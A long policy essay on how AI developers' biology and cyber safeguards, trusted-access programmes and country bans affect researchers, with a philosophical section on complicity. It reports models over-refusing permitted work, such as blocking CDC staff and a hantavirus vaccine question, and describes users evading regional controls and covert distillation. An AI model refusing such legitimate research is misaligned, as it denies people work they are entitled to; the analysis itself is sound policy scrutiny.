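The same announcement allows a rare comparison of one model under two sets of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding work, Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable with its ordinary safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 took over whenever the cyber safeguards intervened, which Anthropic thinks probably lowered Fable's score. Some of the five-point gap may be noise, but if the rest is real, the safeguards measurably reduce performance even on work that is mostly not about security.

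In May 2026, before these changes, a security practitioner complained about Anthropic's vetting in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*. The writer compared the company's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security workers looser safeguards, to banks' checks on their customers. A bank establishes what a customer normally does so that it can spot abnormal activity. In the writer's account, Anthropic's programme likewise rejects commands that depart from a baseline because they look potentially malicious. That approach suits a bank better than a security firm, whose staff are paid to do things that look malicious. The writer could not tell whether Anthropic was protecting itself from lawsuits or was worried about safety.

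Approval does not always solve the problem at OpenAI either. Daybreak Blue gives testers almost no help with advanced offensive work, so those who need it have to qualify for Daybreak Red.

### A block during an outbreak

The best-known case in public health occurred during an outbreak of hantavirus, a family of rodent-borne viruses that can cause fatal lung disease in people. Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Digital Trends summarised. The summary does not specify the model, how long the interruption lasted or how it affected the CDC's work, so the case is not evidence that anyone came to harm.

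Members of the public have also been refused. In May 2026, the Hacker News user pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that when asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, Claude Opus 4.7 did not answer. The safety filter paused the chat and offered to continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model. Any virology textbook covers a question this general, so refusing to answer it prevents very little.

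Few users are easier to verify than the CDC. It is part of the government with which Anthropic was planning its restricted releases, and its purpose is to control disease. If a filter could block its staff during an emergency, a university or hospital with no contacts at the company would presumably find it harder to get help in time. Vetting that takes weeks is tolerable for a ten-year drug programme, but it could last longer than the most important part of an outbreak.

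OpenAI's executives, by contrast, were wary of broad refusals in biology because people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers, Digital Trends reported from the same investigation. Still, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

### Who can get the safeguards loosened

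Both companies offer these researchers trusted access. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's main offer for biologists is the GPT-Rosalind family, which has two tiers, Research and Discovery.

| Programme | What approval gives | Who can apply | Where, in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adjusted for professional research; other safeguards stay on | Life-science professionals, once enrolment opened beyond the first participants | Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations in September; Anthropic planned to add other countries |
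| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Certain Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards; Mythos models to follow | Individuals and organisations that do defensive security work | The same limit applied to Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Organisations with an OpenAI business contract, after a separate review | Eligible organisations worldwide |
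| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | An existing Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring than Research | Organisations with an OpenAI business contract | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Free places for a laboratory, but no connection to the lab's own software through OpenAI's programming interface | Laboratories at US universities | United States only |

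OpenAI also limited access at first, offering GPT‑Rosalind in April only to enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It opened the programme to eligible organisations elsewhere on 11 September. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research institute.

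OpenAI asks whether an applicant does legitimate research with clear public benefit, guards against misuse, and keeps the model within a secure environment. OpenAI's early preview form, *Request access*, was more specific. An organisation had to show it had procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It had to limit access to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly. The person filling in the form had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business information.

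According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, once OpenAI has finished its reviews, an owner or administrator of the organisation must accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of its university, and approval for Discovery does not include Research. The page gives no expiry period or renewal schedule for approvals. Applicants who want to question a decision can contact the support team.

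These are sensible conditions for access to a hazardous tool, but meeting them costs roughly the same for a department of six as for a company of six thousand, so the burden is much heavier for the smaller applicant. Moderna already employs people who write insider-risk policies, but a small academic laboratory usually doesn't. OpenAI's separate initiative for defence against biological threats, announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, removes part of the cost by paying for access and helping with the launch, but only for developers that OpenAI chooses to trust.

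Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Mythos-class traffic was a problem for customers with confidential data, and in September the company promised large customers a system that would keep the records in cloud storage they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. At OpenAI, approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically include zero data retention, and the protections in enterprise contracts do not automatically cover the Academic Plan. A laboratory with patients' records or unpublished sequences must settle these privacy questions with its own ethics board and lawyers before it can use the models.

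Access from abroad can also disappear suddenly. On 12 June the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Fable 5 returned at the start of July. Because the order was aimed at foreigners, a foreign laboratory that plans a project around one of these models has to allow for another such order.

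### A laboratory outside the first wave

Refusals can hinder laboratories that study local diseases. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a vaccine researcher describes answering a call from Nigeria's federal government for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic disease that rodents spread in West Africa. The researcher wanted to choose viral sequences for a vaccine based on the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help, while the Chinese model DeepSeek helped complete the design. This is one person's account and omits the exact prompts and model versions, and the design still had to go through laboratory evaluation.

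Suppose a Nigerian university laboratory with the same project had looked for better access in autumn 2026. Fable 5.1 would have passed its questions on virology and molecular design to Opus 5. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* had announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists around the world, and the laboratory's head could have applied for some. But Anthropic also limited biologists and chemists on that plan to Opus models. In September, the Life Sciences Verification Program could not have given the laboratory Mythos 5.1, which was available only to US organisations.

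GPT-Rosalind was the most promising route after 11 September. The laboratory could have applied, but it could not have used the free Academic Plan, so the university would have had to pay for a business contract with OpenAI and meet the governance and security conditions. If OpenAI had approved the laboratory for Discovery, it would have received the older Rosalind model, with closer monitoring. A laboratory at an American university doing the same work could have applied for free places from the start of the Academic Plan, and by September an American organisation could also have hoped to join Anthropic's first group.

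Anthropic had already shown that it could work with foreign organisations. In June it extended Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, as MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reported. The partners were in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements. The expansion was for defending computer systems, and it left out most laboratories that study infectious disease. Researchers have even less access in the few countries where Anthropic allows no use at all, which include China, Iran and Russia according to Common Dreams.

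AI companies have good reasons to admit foreign laboratories slowly and vet them carefully. An institution is harder to check when the company doesn't know the local regulators, biosafety standards or identity documents. A laboratory near an outbreak may also have easier access to a dangerous virus, so help from a model could add more risk there. But these reasons don't justify excluding a whole country once a laboratory there has passed vetting.

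The researchers with the strongest claim to an exception may also find it hardest to get one. Dangerous viruses are a specialist interest for most American biologists but a local emergency for some Nigerian ones, so a rule that blocks virology as a subject takes more from countries where such diseases circulate, even if its wording is the same everywhere. Nipah virus, for example, causes outbreaks mainly in Bangladesh and India. A Nipah protein was among three targets for which Mythos 5.1 produced binders about ten times stronger than the best competition designs that Anthropic compared them with, though an earlier design for a different part of the protein had come close. When Anthropic announced the result, no laboratory in Bangladesh or India could use the model.

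Nobody outside the companies can measure how common such cases are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its refusal or fallback rates by country, or how many applicants it accepts and rejects from each one. The 85% and 60% reductions are averages, so they don't show whether the relief was spread evenly or went mostly to users in rich countries. The companies could supply much of the missing data, because they need to know roughly where users are to enforce their lists of supported regions, and their access programmes ask applicants to identify their institutions.

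## Why do developers shut out whole countries?

When the gene-therapy researcher in Brazil asks Fable about viral shells, a weaker model answers, and she can still use Fable for her budget and lectures. A colleague who does the same work in Shanghai is not allowed to use Fable at all. Anthropic applies a hazard rule to the Brazilian's question, while its regional rule excludes her colleague regardless of the question. Companies defend regional rules partly as protection against misuse, but sanctions, foreign regulation and commercial rivalry also shape them.

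### The lists of supported regions

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI publishes no list of excluded places, but in June 2026 those missing from the supported list included China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Afghanistan, Sudan, Yemen and Mali were all on the list, so OpenAI was not simply sorting countries by how dangerous they are. Anthropic blocks Claude in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to *Anthropic report* by the physician Céline Gounder (2026).

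These rules depend on location, not nationality. OpenAI's *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns customers that they may be unable to log in while in an unsupported country. OpenAI also blocks users whose payment method comes from an unsupported country, so a Chinese student in Singapore can use ChatGPT, but not if she pays with a card from a Chinese bank.

American companies have little choice about shutting out a few countries. The United States has broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and a company needs a licence or an exemption to do business there. Similar restrictions cover some Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, which probably explains why OpenAI lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions". OpenAI's terms once had a separate clause on embargoed countries and people on US sanctions lists. EarldridgeJazzedPineda quoted it in *The service is only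 available in some countries approved by its government*, on a site that reviews terms of service, but a member of the site's staff could not find the wording in March 2026.

US law restricts dealings with particular Chinese organisations, but no general embargo required OpenAI or Anthropic to turn away ordinary users in China when they first left it off their lists of supported countries. China's own rules also require a government review before a company offers a chatbot to the public, so an American developer could not simply have launched one there. US sanctions on Russia, Belarus and Venezuela have been broader than those on China but short of a full embargo, so the companies' own caution probably explains part of their absence from those countries.

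Some gaps have little to do with either hazard or sanctions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries, but still no Canada* reported that Anthropic left out Canada when it opened Claude to users in 95 countries in 2023. OpenAI's list omitted Saudi Arabia in January 2023, an absence that abooodksa2005 (2023) called "very weird" in *Why is OpenAI API not supported in certain countries?*. OpenAI has since added the country. In its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, Meta withheld the image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union, whose regulations it had criticised.

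### Ownership as well as location

Many Chinese start-ups had been using OpenAI's API although China was not a supported country. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers there that it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting 9 July. The absence of American products has spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

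Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. So in September 2025 the company barred any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The Financial Times thought the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and pointed to the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. A commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

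The rule can treat neighbours very differently. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, all the firm's staff lose Claude at work, including the Singaporeans. A Chinese citizen who works for a locally owned firm next door keeps it. A 40% Chinese stake is below the majority threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude the firm if the stake gives the shareholder control, because majority ownership is only one case the rule covers.

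Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries might use Claude to build products for the Chinese military or to train models that compete with American ones. The concern about rival models is mainly commercial and geopolitical, but it has some connection with hazard. Training a model on another model's answers is called *distillation*, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The report accuses seven laboratories in China of covertly distilling Claude.

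### Five cases in biology

The same report, published in September 2026, contains Anthropic's main public evidence on biological research from unsupported regions. It describes five cases in which users evaded the regional controls and, according to Anthropic, tried to hide the purpose of their research.

| Research | What Anthropic's biology safeguards did |
| --- | --- |
| A grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked all the related requests |
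| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models; the researcher used two weak ones, mostly for clerical help |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Allowed it, given the focus on weakening the virus; Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| An atlas of venom toxins and a tool for optimising them, with painkillers among the aims | Largely allowed it |
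| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. It had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

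The hazard rule did not stop the work in the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin cases, but Anthropic banned the accounts anyway. For venom and toxins, it gave evasion of its regional restrictions as the reason. A researcher in Boston with the same venom project would presumably have kept her account.

Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official for biological defence who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic made. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases how, if at all, the research was related to a weapons programme. He pointed out that the pathogens were all current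 public-health threats, and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Another virologist, Marc Eloit, had seen no example of work the researchers could not have done without AI, though he thought AI made the protocols accessible to more people. Outsiders cannot settle these disagreements because Anthropic withheld the details they would need. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quoted a member of the public who complained that the claims could not be verified.

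The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, replied to the sceptics that the users in all five cases had hidden their identity and tried to get round the guardrails, which conscientious researchers hardly ever do. But any scientist in a barred country, whether honest or working on weapons, has to hide her location to use Claude, so hiding it is weak evidence of her intent. An unnamed biosecurity expert similarly told Gounder that the cases fit legitimate researchers who wanted the help their American and European counterparts get. Hiding the subject of the work is more suspicious. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports, although a wish to protect unpublished results could also explain that.

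### Does location predict misuse?

Weber argues that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so American companies must deny those countries' researchers the most capable models. The public cannot see most of the intelligence behind such claims, and the accused governments dispute them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford whom Wain-Hobson quotes, says that the US State Department accuses North Korea and Russia of having programmes but only suspects Iran and China of having them. China and Russia accuse the United States in turn.

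Even if Weber is right, a regional block stops many harmless people. The discussion of classifiers used invented figures of 100 malicious conversations among 10 million about biology. If the barred countries would supply 5% of all the conversations but half of the malicious ones, one conversation in 10,000 from those countries would be malicious, compared with one in 190,000 from everywhere else. A conversation from a barred country would be 19 times as likely to be malicious, yet a block would stop 9,999 harmless conversations for each malicious one.

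A classifier that catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly blocks 0.15% of harmless ones would stop 47 or 48 of the 50 malicious conversations from the barred countries, along with about 750 harmless ones. Adding a regional block would stop two or three more malicious conversations and about 499,000 more harmless ones. The block looks better if state programmes disguise their work well. If the classifier caught only 20% of their conversations, the block would stop 40 more, along with about 12,500 harmless conversations for each one.

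These calculations assume that nobody evades the block. Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request, but its operator returned within days. A state laboratory can probably afford more help with evasion than a student can, so a block that can be evaded may stop a larger share of harmless users than of dangerous ones.

The published cases do not show the real figures, because Anthropic picked the five for being notable and found the 35 research efforts by searching only activity linked to adversarial states. It has not published results of a similar search of American or European institutions. Serious misuse also comes from other countries. The report describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic does not mention any evasion of regional restrictions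 in that case.

The best evidence that location matters concerns conventional weapons. Of six cases Anthropic described, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one of the Chinese cases, a user with links to a military academy built software for choosing air-defence targets, and its default scenario became a set of targets in Taiwan. This evidence supports Anthropic's worry about military use but has little bearing on the risk of an epidemic.

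### Could the companies screen people instead?

Koblentz would judge a biology project by the researcher's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own cases, that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through trusted-access programmes that check users and institutions.

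Such checks could miss a programme like Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company could establish that a virologist is honest and still help a weapons programme through her. It would have to vet her institution too, and it has little hope of auditing a laboratory in a state that conceals its military work. The state could also compel an approved researcher to hand over what she had learned.

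These are good reasons to refuse advanced virology to a laboratory under such a government, but poor reasons to refuse a cardiologist in Shanghai help with a patient leaflet. Anthropic already uses classifiers to separate these kinds of request for all its users, and it could do the same in China if biological hazard were its only concern. But classifiers there would not stop distillation or address its concern about data that the state can demand.

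Scientists who stay in a barred country have no permitted way to use the company's models. They have no account from which to apply for trusted access, and a colleague abroad who lends them one risks losing it, because OpenAI may suspend people who offer access to users in unsupported places. These scientists can still read the literature and use Chinese models. The further those models fall behind the blocked ones, the more honest scientists lose and the more harm the block may prevent.

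### Region blocks and refusals compared

| | Region block | Refusal of a hazardous topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth | Every subject, for everyone in the place or at a firm with barred owners | One subject, for users everywhere |
| Evidence | Location, means of payment or ownership | The content of the request, sometimes with the user's record |
| Chance to rebut | Show that the company has the location or ownership wrong | Explain the purpose, complain about a false positive or apply for trusted access |

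According to Wain-Hobson, Google told the BBC that somebody had tried to get its AI model, Gemini, to write a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. A refusal can stop such an open request wherever it comes from, and its wording is strong evidence against the user. Anthropic considers such openness a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. A regional block therefore adds the most protection against capable people who hide their purpose, but they are also the most likely to hide their location.

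The two kinds of rule differ most in whether people can rebut them. A chemist whose question Fable blocks can at least argue that the question is harmless. The researcher in Shanghai has no similar argument, because Anthropic excludes her for being in China and has her location right. OpenAI tells people who see the unsupported-country error after returning to a supported country to clear their browser's stored data, try another browser and then contact support, which can help them cancel a subscription if they still can't use the service. These steps help people whose location OpenAI has got wrong.

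## Is a refusal a rule for others or only a way to avoid complicity?

Developers can argue that they need no mandate to refuse, because nobody needs one to decline to help. A virologist who suspected that a stranger asking her for advice wanted to start an epidemic could send him away without public authorization. She would not be governing him, because he could ask somebody else and she would have limited only her own conduct. If a developer's refusals are like hers, they are not rules for other people, and the question of their legitimacy does not arise.

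A well-known case by the philosopher Bernard Williams supports this defence. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* describes George, a chemist with small children and poor health who cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the research will go ahead without him, and the next candidate would pursue it more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would tell George to take the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains Williams's objection that this reasoning holds people responsible for too much, including what others do. He also thought that nobody could reason this way and keep their integrity.

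Integrity is a better reason for a person to refuse than for a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes Williams's concern as being about alienating individuals from their deepest values and projects, and it is doubtful that a corporation has any. Its staff do, and it may refuse partly for their sake. But theories of complicity give a company a stronger defence for refusing, because they depend mainly on what an agent knowingly contributes to a wrong.

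### What makes someone complicit

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a causal, or at least potentially causal, contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Robbers who carry out a raid together are more than complicit, because each of them commits the crime. Someone who merely pardons the raid years later is not complicit, because they contributed nothing to it.

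Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice has to make a difference. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argued that accomplices do, through the person who commits the wrong. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied that someone who gives a burglar spare tools is an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them. His book on complicity uses the example of the bombing of Dresden, in which about 1,000 aircraft killed perhaps 35,000 civilians. According to the review *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 999 aircraft would have killed just as many, so no single crew made a difference. Kutz held that each airman was still accountable because each had intentionally taken part.

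Kutz's account helps developers less than it first seems to, because it depends on that intention. A developer whose model is fooled into helping an attacker has not intentionally joined the attack. Kutz notes a similar division in criminal law. In Britain an accomplice need only know that the help will tend to assist a crime, while the dominant American rule requires a purpose of assisting it. A developer would almost never count as an accomplice under the American rule, so its worry about complicity is mostly moral.

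Lepora and Goodin's 2013 book combines the main considerations in a formula, which the online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives in symbols. In words it is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how central the help is, how close it comes to the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. Developers do not share an attacker's purpose, so the second half is zero for them, but the first half can still be large. The scores below, between 0 and 1, are invented.

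| Who asks for biological help | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Developer's blame if it answers | Would refusing prevent harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker who states his aim and has no other source | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Attacker who states his aim, when another model would answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | No |
| Attacker who passes as a gene-therapy researcher and has no other source | 0.02 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.008 | Yes |
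| Real gene-therapy researcher | any | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | No |

A developer that wanted only to avoid complicity would refuse a declared attacker every time, even when a rival's model would give the same answer and refusing would prevent nothing, because it would still be to blame for answering. It would worry much less about an attacker who convincingly poses as a researcher. Refusing that attacker would prevent harm, but a developer that answers in good faith is hardly to blame.

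### When the same answer is available elsewhere

Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that if he does not sell, somebody else will. The dealer may be right that there would be just as many arms deals without him. But Gardner thinks the dealer must still justify his own deals, and cannot offset them against the deals his rivals would have made. The dealer could cite those rival deals in his defence only if he had sold weapons to prevent them, and people rarely sell weapons for that reason. Gardner also points out that help often does make the difference to whether a wrong is done, which supports a general rule against helping likely wrongdoers even when the help may turn out to be unnecessary.

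Avoiding complicity is still a reason to refuse when a rival will answer. It may be a weaker reason, since Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as less essential if the wrong could easily have happened without it. Refusing in that case prevents no harm, so prevention is no longer a reason to refuse.

The developers' 2025 frameworks differed in this way. Meta's test of whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe makes sense if the aim is prevention. Anthropic and OpenAI compared their models with the tools of earlier years. That comparison overstates the harm prevented, but it is easier to defend if a company wants to know how much its own product would contribute to an attack.

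### Narrow refusals and wide ones

Avoiding complicity fully explains why a developer refuses someone who openly asks for help with a weapon of mass killing. The developer would knowingly contribute to an extremely serious wrong if it answered. It has good reason to refuse even if every rival would answer, and it needs no mandate to do so.

Professionals who refuse a service for reasons of conscience usually still owe the other person an alternative. Noesen, a devout Catholic pharmacist in Wisconsin, declined to dispense a woman's contraceptives. He also refused to transfer the prescription or tell her where she could fill it, because he thought that this too would be taking part. According to Santa Clara University's *Conscientious refusal*, an administrative law judge found that a pharmacist who objects must ensure that the customer has an alternative.

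The usual compromise in medicine is for clinicians who object to a service to refer the patient to someone who will provide it. As *Conscience at the End of Life* points out, this works as if everyone assumed that the objector was morally mistaken. People who shared the objection would try to stop the service altogether. Nobody expects a developer to refer a would-be poisoner to a more permissive model, because people share the developer's objection.

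The gene-therapy researcher whose question about viral shells trips a classifier is more like Noesen's customer. Her work is lawful and useful, so helping her would not make the developer complicit in any wrong. If the developer objected only to its own involvement, it should be content for her to get a full answer elsewhere. Passing her to a fallback model is a partial referral to a weaker service.

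The developer blocks her because it cannot tell her from a disguised attacker. In the invented classifier example earlier, one conversation in 100,000 was malicious. A hardware shop that sells hammers at those odds does not become an accomplice to murder. A developer can reply that a hammer cannot kill millions of people. In the earlier examples, stopping one attacker saved between 100 and 5,000 expected lives. At one attacker per 100,000 conversations, answering them all would therefore cause between 0.001 and 0.05 expected deaths per conversation, and the upper figure is a strong reason for care.

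But this is an argument about outcomes. It depends on the uplift, what rivals offer and how many attackers there are, and anyone making it honestly must also count the deaths that a delayed vaccine might cause. A developer that relies on it, unlike the virologist who sends away a man she suspects, is deciding how much risk everyone should bear and which harmless people should give something up to reduce it.

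### The developer's own part in the risk

Developers can justify some of the wide blocking as a way to avoid complicity. Unlike the virologist, who did nothing to make the stranger dangerous, a developer trained the model and sells access to it. Helping to create a risk can itself be complicity, since Lepora and Goodin, like Kutz, hold that a contribution can count even if it is only potentially causal. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, considers a woman who supplies a gun for an armed robbery in return for a quarter of the loot. In his view she is directly liable because she culpably risked causing the crime, so her liability does not have to derive from the robber's.

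The developer's position is less extreme, but it knows that some of its users may be attackers, even if it cannot identify them. This general knowledge raises its responsibility for the disguised attacker. If the score in the table rose from 0.02 to 0.5, the blame would rise from 0.008 to 0.2. On this view, the wide block is a way to avoid carelessness with a dangerous product.

This is a good reply, but it justifies only reasonable precautions, and what is reasonable depends partly on how much they burden honest users. It supported Anthropic's broad classifier best at the launch of Fable 5, when the company had no more precise one. It supports blocking a researcher much less once the company can check who she is.

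The reply also raises the question of why the developer built the model at all. If the developer says that less careful firms would have built one anyway, it is making much the same argument as George's older colleague. Gardner would allow the argument only if the developer really built its model to reduce the danger from those firms.

### Bans, warnings, copying and lobbying

Some account bans are continued refusals. A shopkeeper who learns that a customer plans a murder should not sell him rope the next day, however ordinary the purchase. Likewise, what a developer learns from one request makes it more responsible for how it answers the next. Monitoring users therefore creates some of the complicity that banning them avoids. Once OpenAI has flagged an account as high risk, it can no longer say it had no reason to suspect the user.

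Anthropic said it closed the venom and toxin accounts for evading its regional restrictions. Those bans can be explained as enforcement of a rule, but not as a way to avoid complicity in a biological attack.

Passing information about users to others goes beyond refusing, because it is meant to stop somebody else and not only to end the developer's own contribution. Gardner accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can make a person an accomplice, although it usually does not, because people can control their own conduct better than they can police other people's. A developer that discovers a credible plot may be the only outsider who knows about it. Reporting it to the police takes little effort and leaves a public authority to decide how to respond, so the developer has much the same reason to report it as any witness would.

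Sharing a user's name with rival developers so that they refuse him too is harder to defend as an act of conscience than simply refusing him. A pharmacist who declined to fill a prescription and then called every other pharmacy in town would be trying to stop the customer from getting the drug at all. If her suspicion was wrong, the customer would also lose his easiest remedy, trying another pharmacy.

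Avoiding complicity is a better reason to resist copying than it may seem. If a model trained on Claude's answers later helped an attacker, Claude would have contributed to the harm, distantly but in a way that is very hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a copied model. This reason applies to hazardous knowledge but not to skill with spreadsheets. A developer that would object just as strongly to a copy with no knowledge of biology or hacking must have another reason, such as protecting its sales or its country's lead. Cholbi (2018), in *Public cartels, private conscience*, describes a similar worry about professionals, who may appeal to conscience when they are really protecting their income.

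Lobbying is the clearest case of a developer wanting to control outcomes. When a developer asks for a law that would make every firm refuse the same requests, it cannot be trying to avoid complicity, because it is not complicit in its rivals' answers. Wanting such a law is reasonable if the danger is real, and lobbying leaves the decision to legislators, who have a mandate at least in their own country. But if the developer argues for the law because one firm's refusals achieve little by themselves, it can hardly also claim that its refusals were never meant to govern anyone else's behaviour.

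### Customers with nowhere else to go

Part of the virologist's defence was that the stranger could ask somebody else. Critics of conscientious refusal object that a supplier who refuses in practice imposes their conscience on customers who have no other supplier. Pharmacists in the United States hold exclusive rights from the state, and Charo (2005), in *The Celestial Fire of Conscience*, argues that this monopoly makes the profession a kind of public utility. She calls it an abuse of public trust to claim unlimited personal autonomy while holding it.

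Cholbi agrees that members of state-protected professions have no basic right to refuse, and contrasts them with grocers. A grocer who sells only vegetarian food is not refusing anyone, because no norm requires grocers to stock meat. AI developers hold no licence that keeps competitors out, so by this test they are more like grocers. But the comparison is weaker if only a few firms have the most capable models and all of them block the same subject, whatever their motives.

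Even a dominant developer has no duty to help an attacker, because the attacker has no claim to such help from anyone. The objection matters for the honest researcher, who loses more as her alternatives disappear. Wicclair, in *Pharmacies, pharmacists, and conscientious objection*, places the main duty on the licensed pharmacy, which must dispense the medicines its community needs, though it should try to accommodate a pharmacist who objects. A frontier developer resembles the pharmacy more than the pharmacist. Charo and Cholbi similarly allow individuals to refuse as long as the profession gives people proper access some other way.

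A developer without a state licence has a weaker duty, but if it blocks harmless work and dominates its market, it should still offer another way to get a full answer. In September 2026, OpenAI had such an option for the gene-therapy researcher in Brazil, if her employer could meet OpenAI's conditions, but Anthropic did not.

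## When does a firm's refusal amount to governing?

A developer that blocks most biology research to stop a few disguised attackers cannot justify the block as a way to avoid complicity. It can still argue that it owns the model, that customers accepted its terms, and that a company may decide for itself what to say. People make such choices every day without a mandate. But the block also resembles a regulation, because a small staff writes a rule for millions of strangers in the name of public safety and can shut out anyone who breaks it.

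### Property, contract and speech

The US Supreme Court considered the limits of an owner's rights in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the whole town of Chickasaw, near Mobile, including its streets and sewers, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious leaflets near the post office without the company's permission and refused to leave. The deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespass.

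The state argued that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. The Court disagreed, writing that "Ownership does not always mean absolute dominion". The more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the users' rights limit his own. Justice Black reasoned that a town council could not have banned the leaflets even if the residents had jointly owned every building, so a single company could not ban them either.

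He also gave weight to the residents' need for uncensored information. That part of the case is closest to the gene-therapy researcher's situation, because she wants to learn something, not broadcast it. But she can work without Claude, whereas Chickasaw's residents could hardly avoid the town's streets.

Contract is a better defence than property, since the researcher accepted the usage policy when she opened her account. But the written policy she accepted allows her question about viral shells, and the classifier blocks it anyway. The developer can also change its terms with about a month's notice, and her only alternative to accepting the change is to leave.

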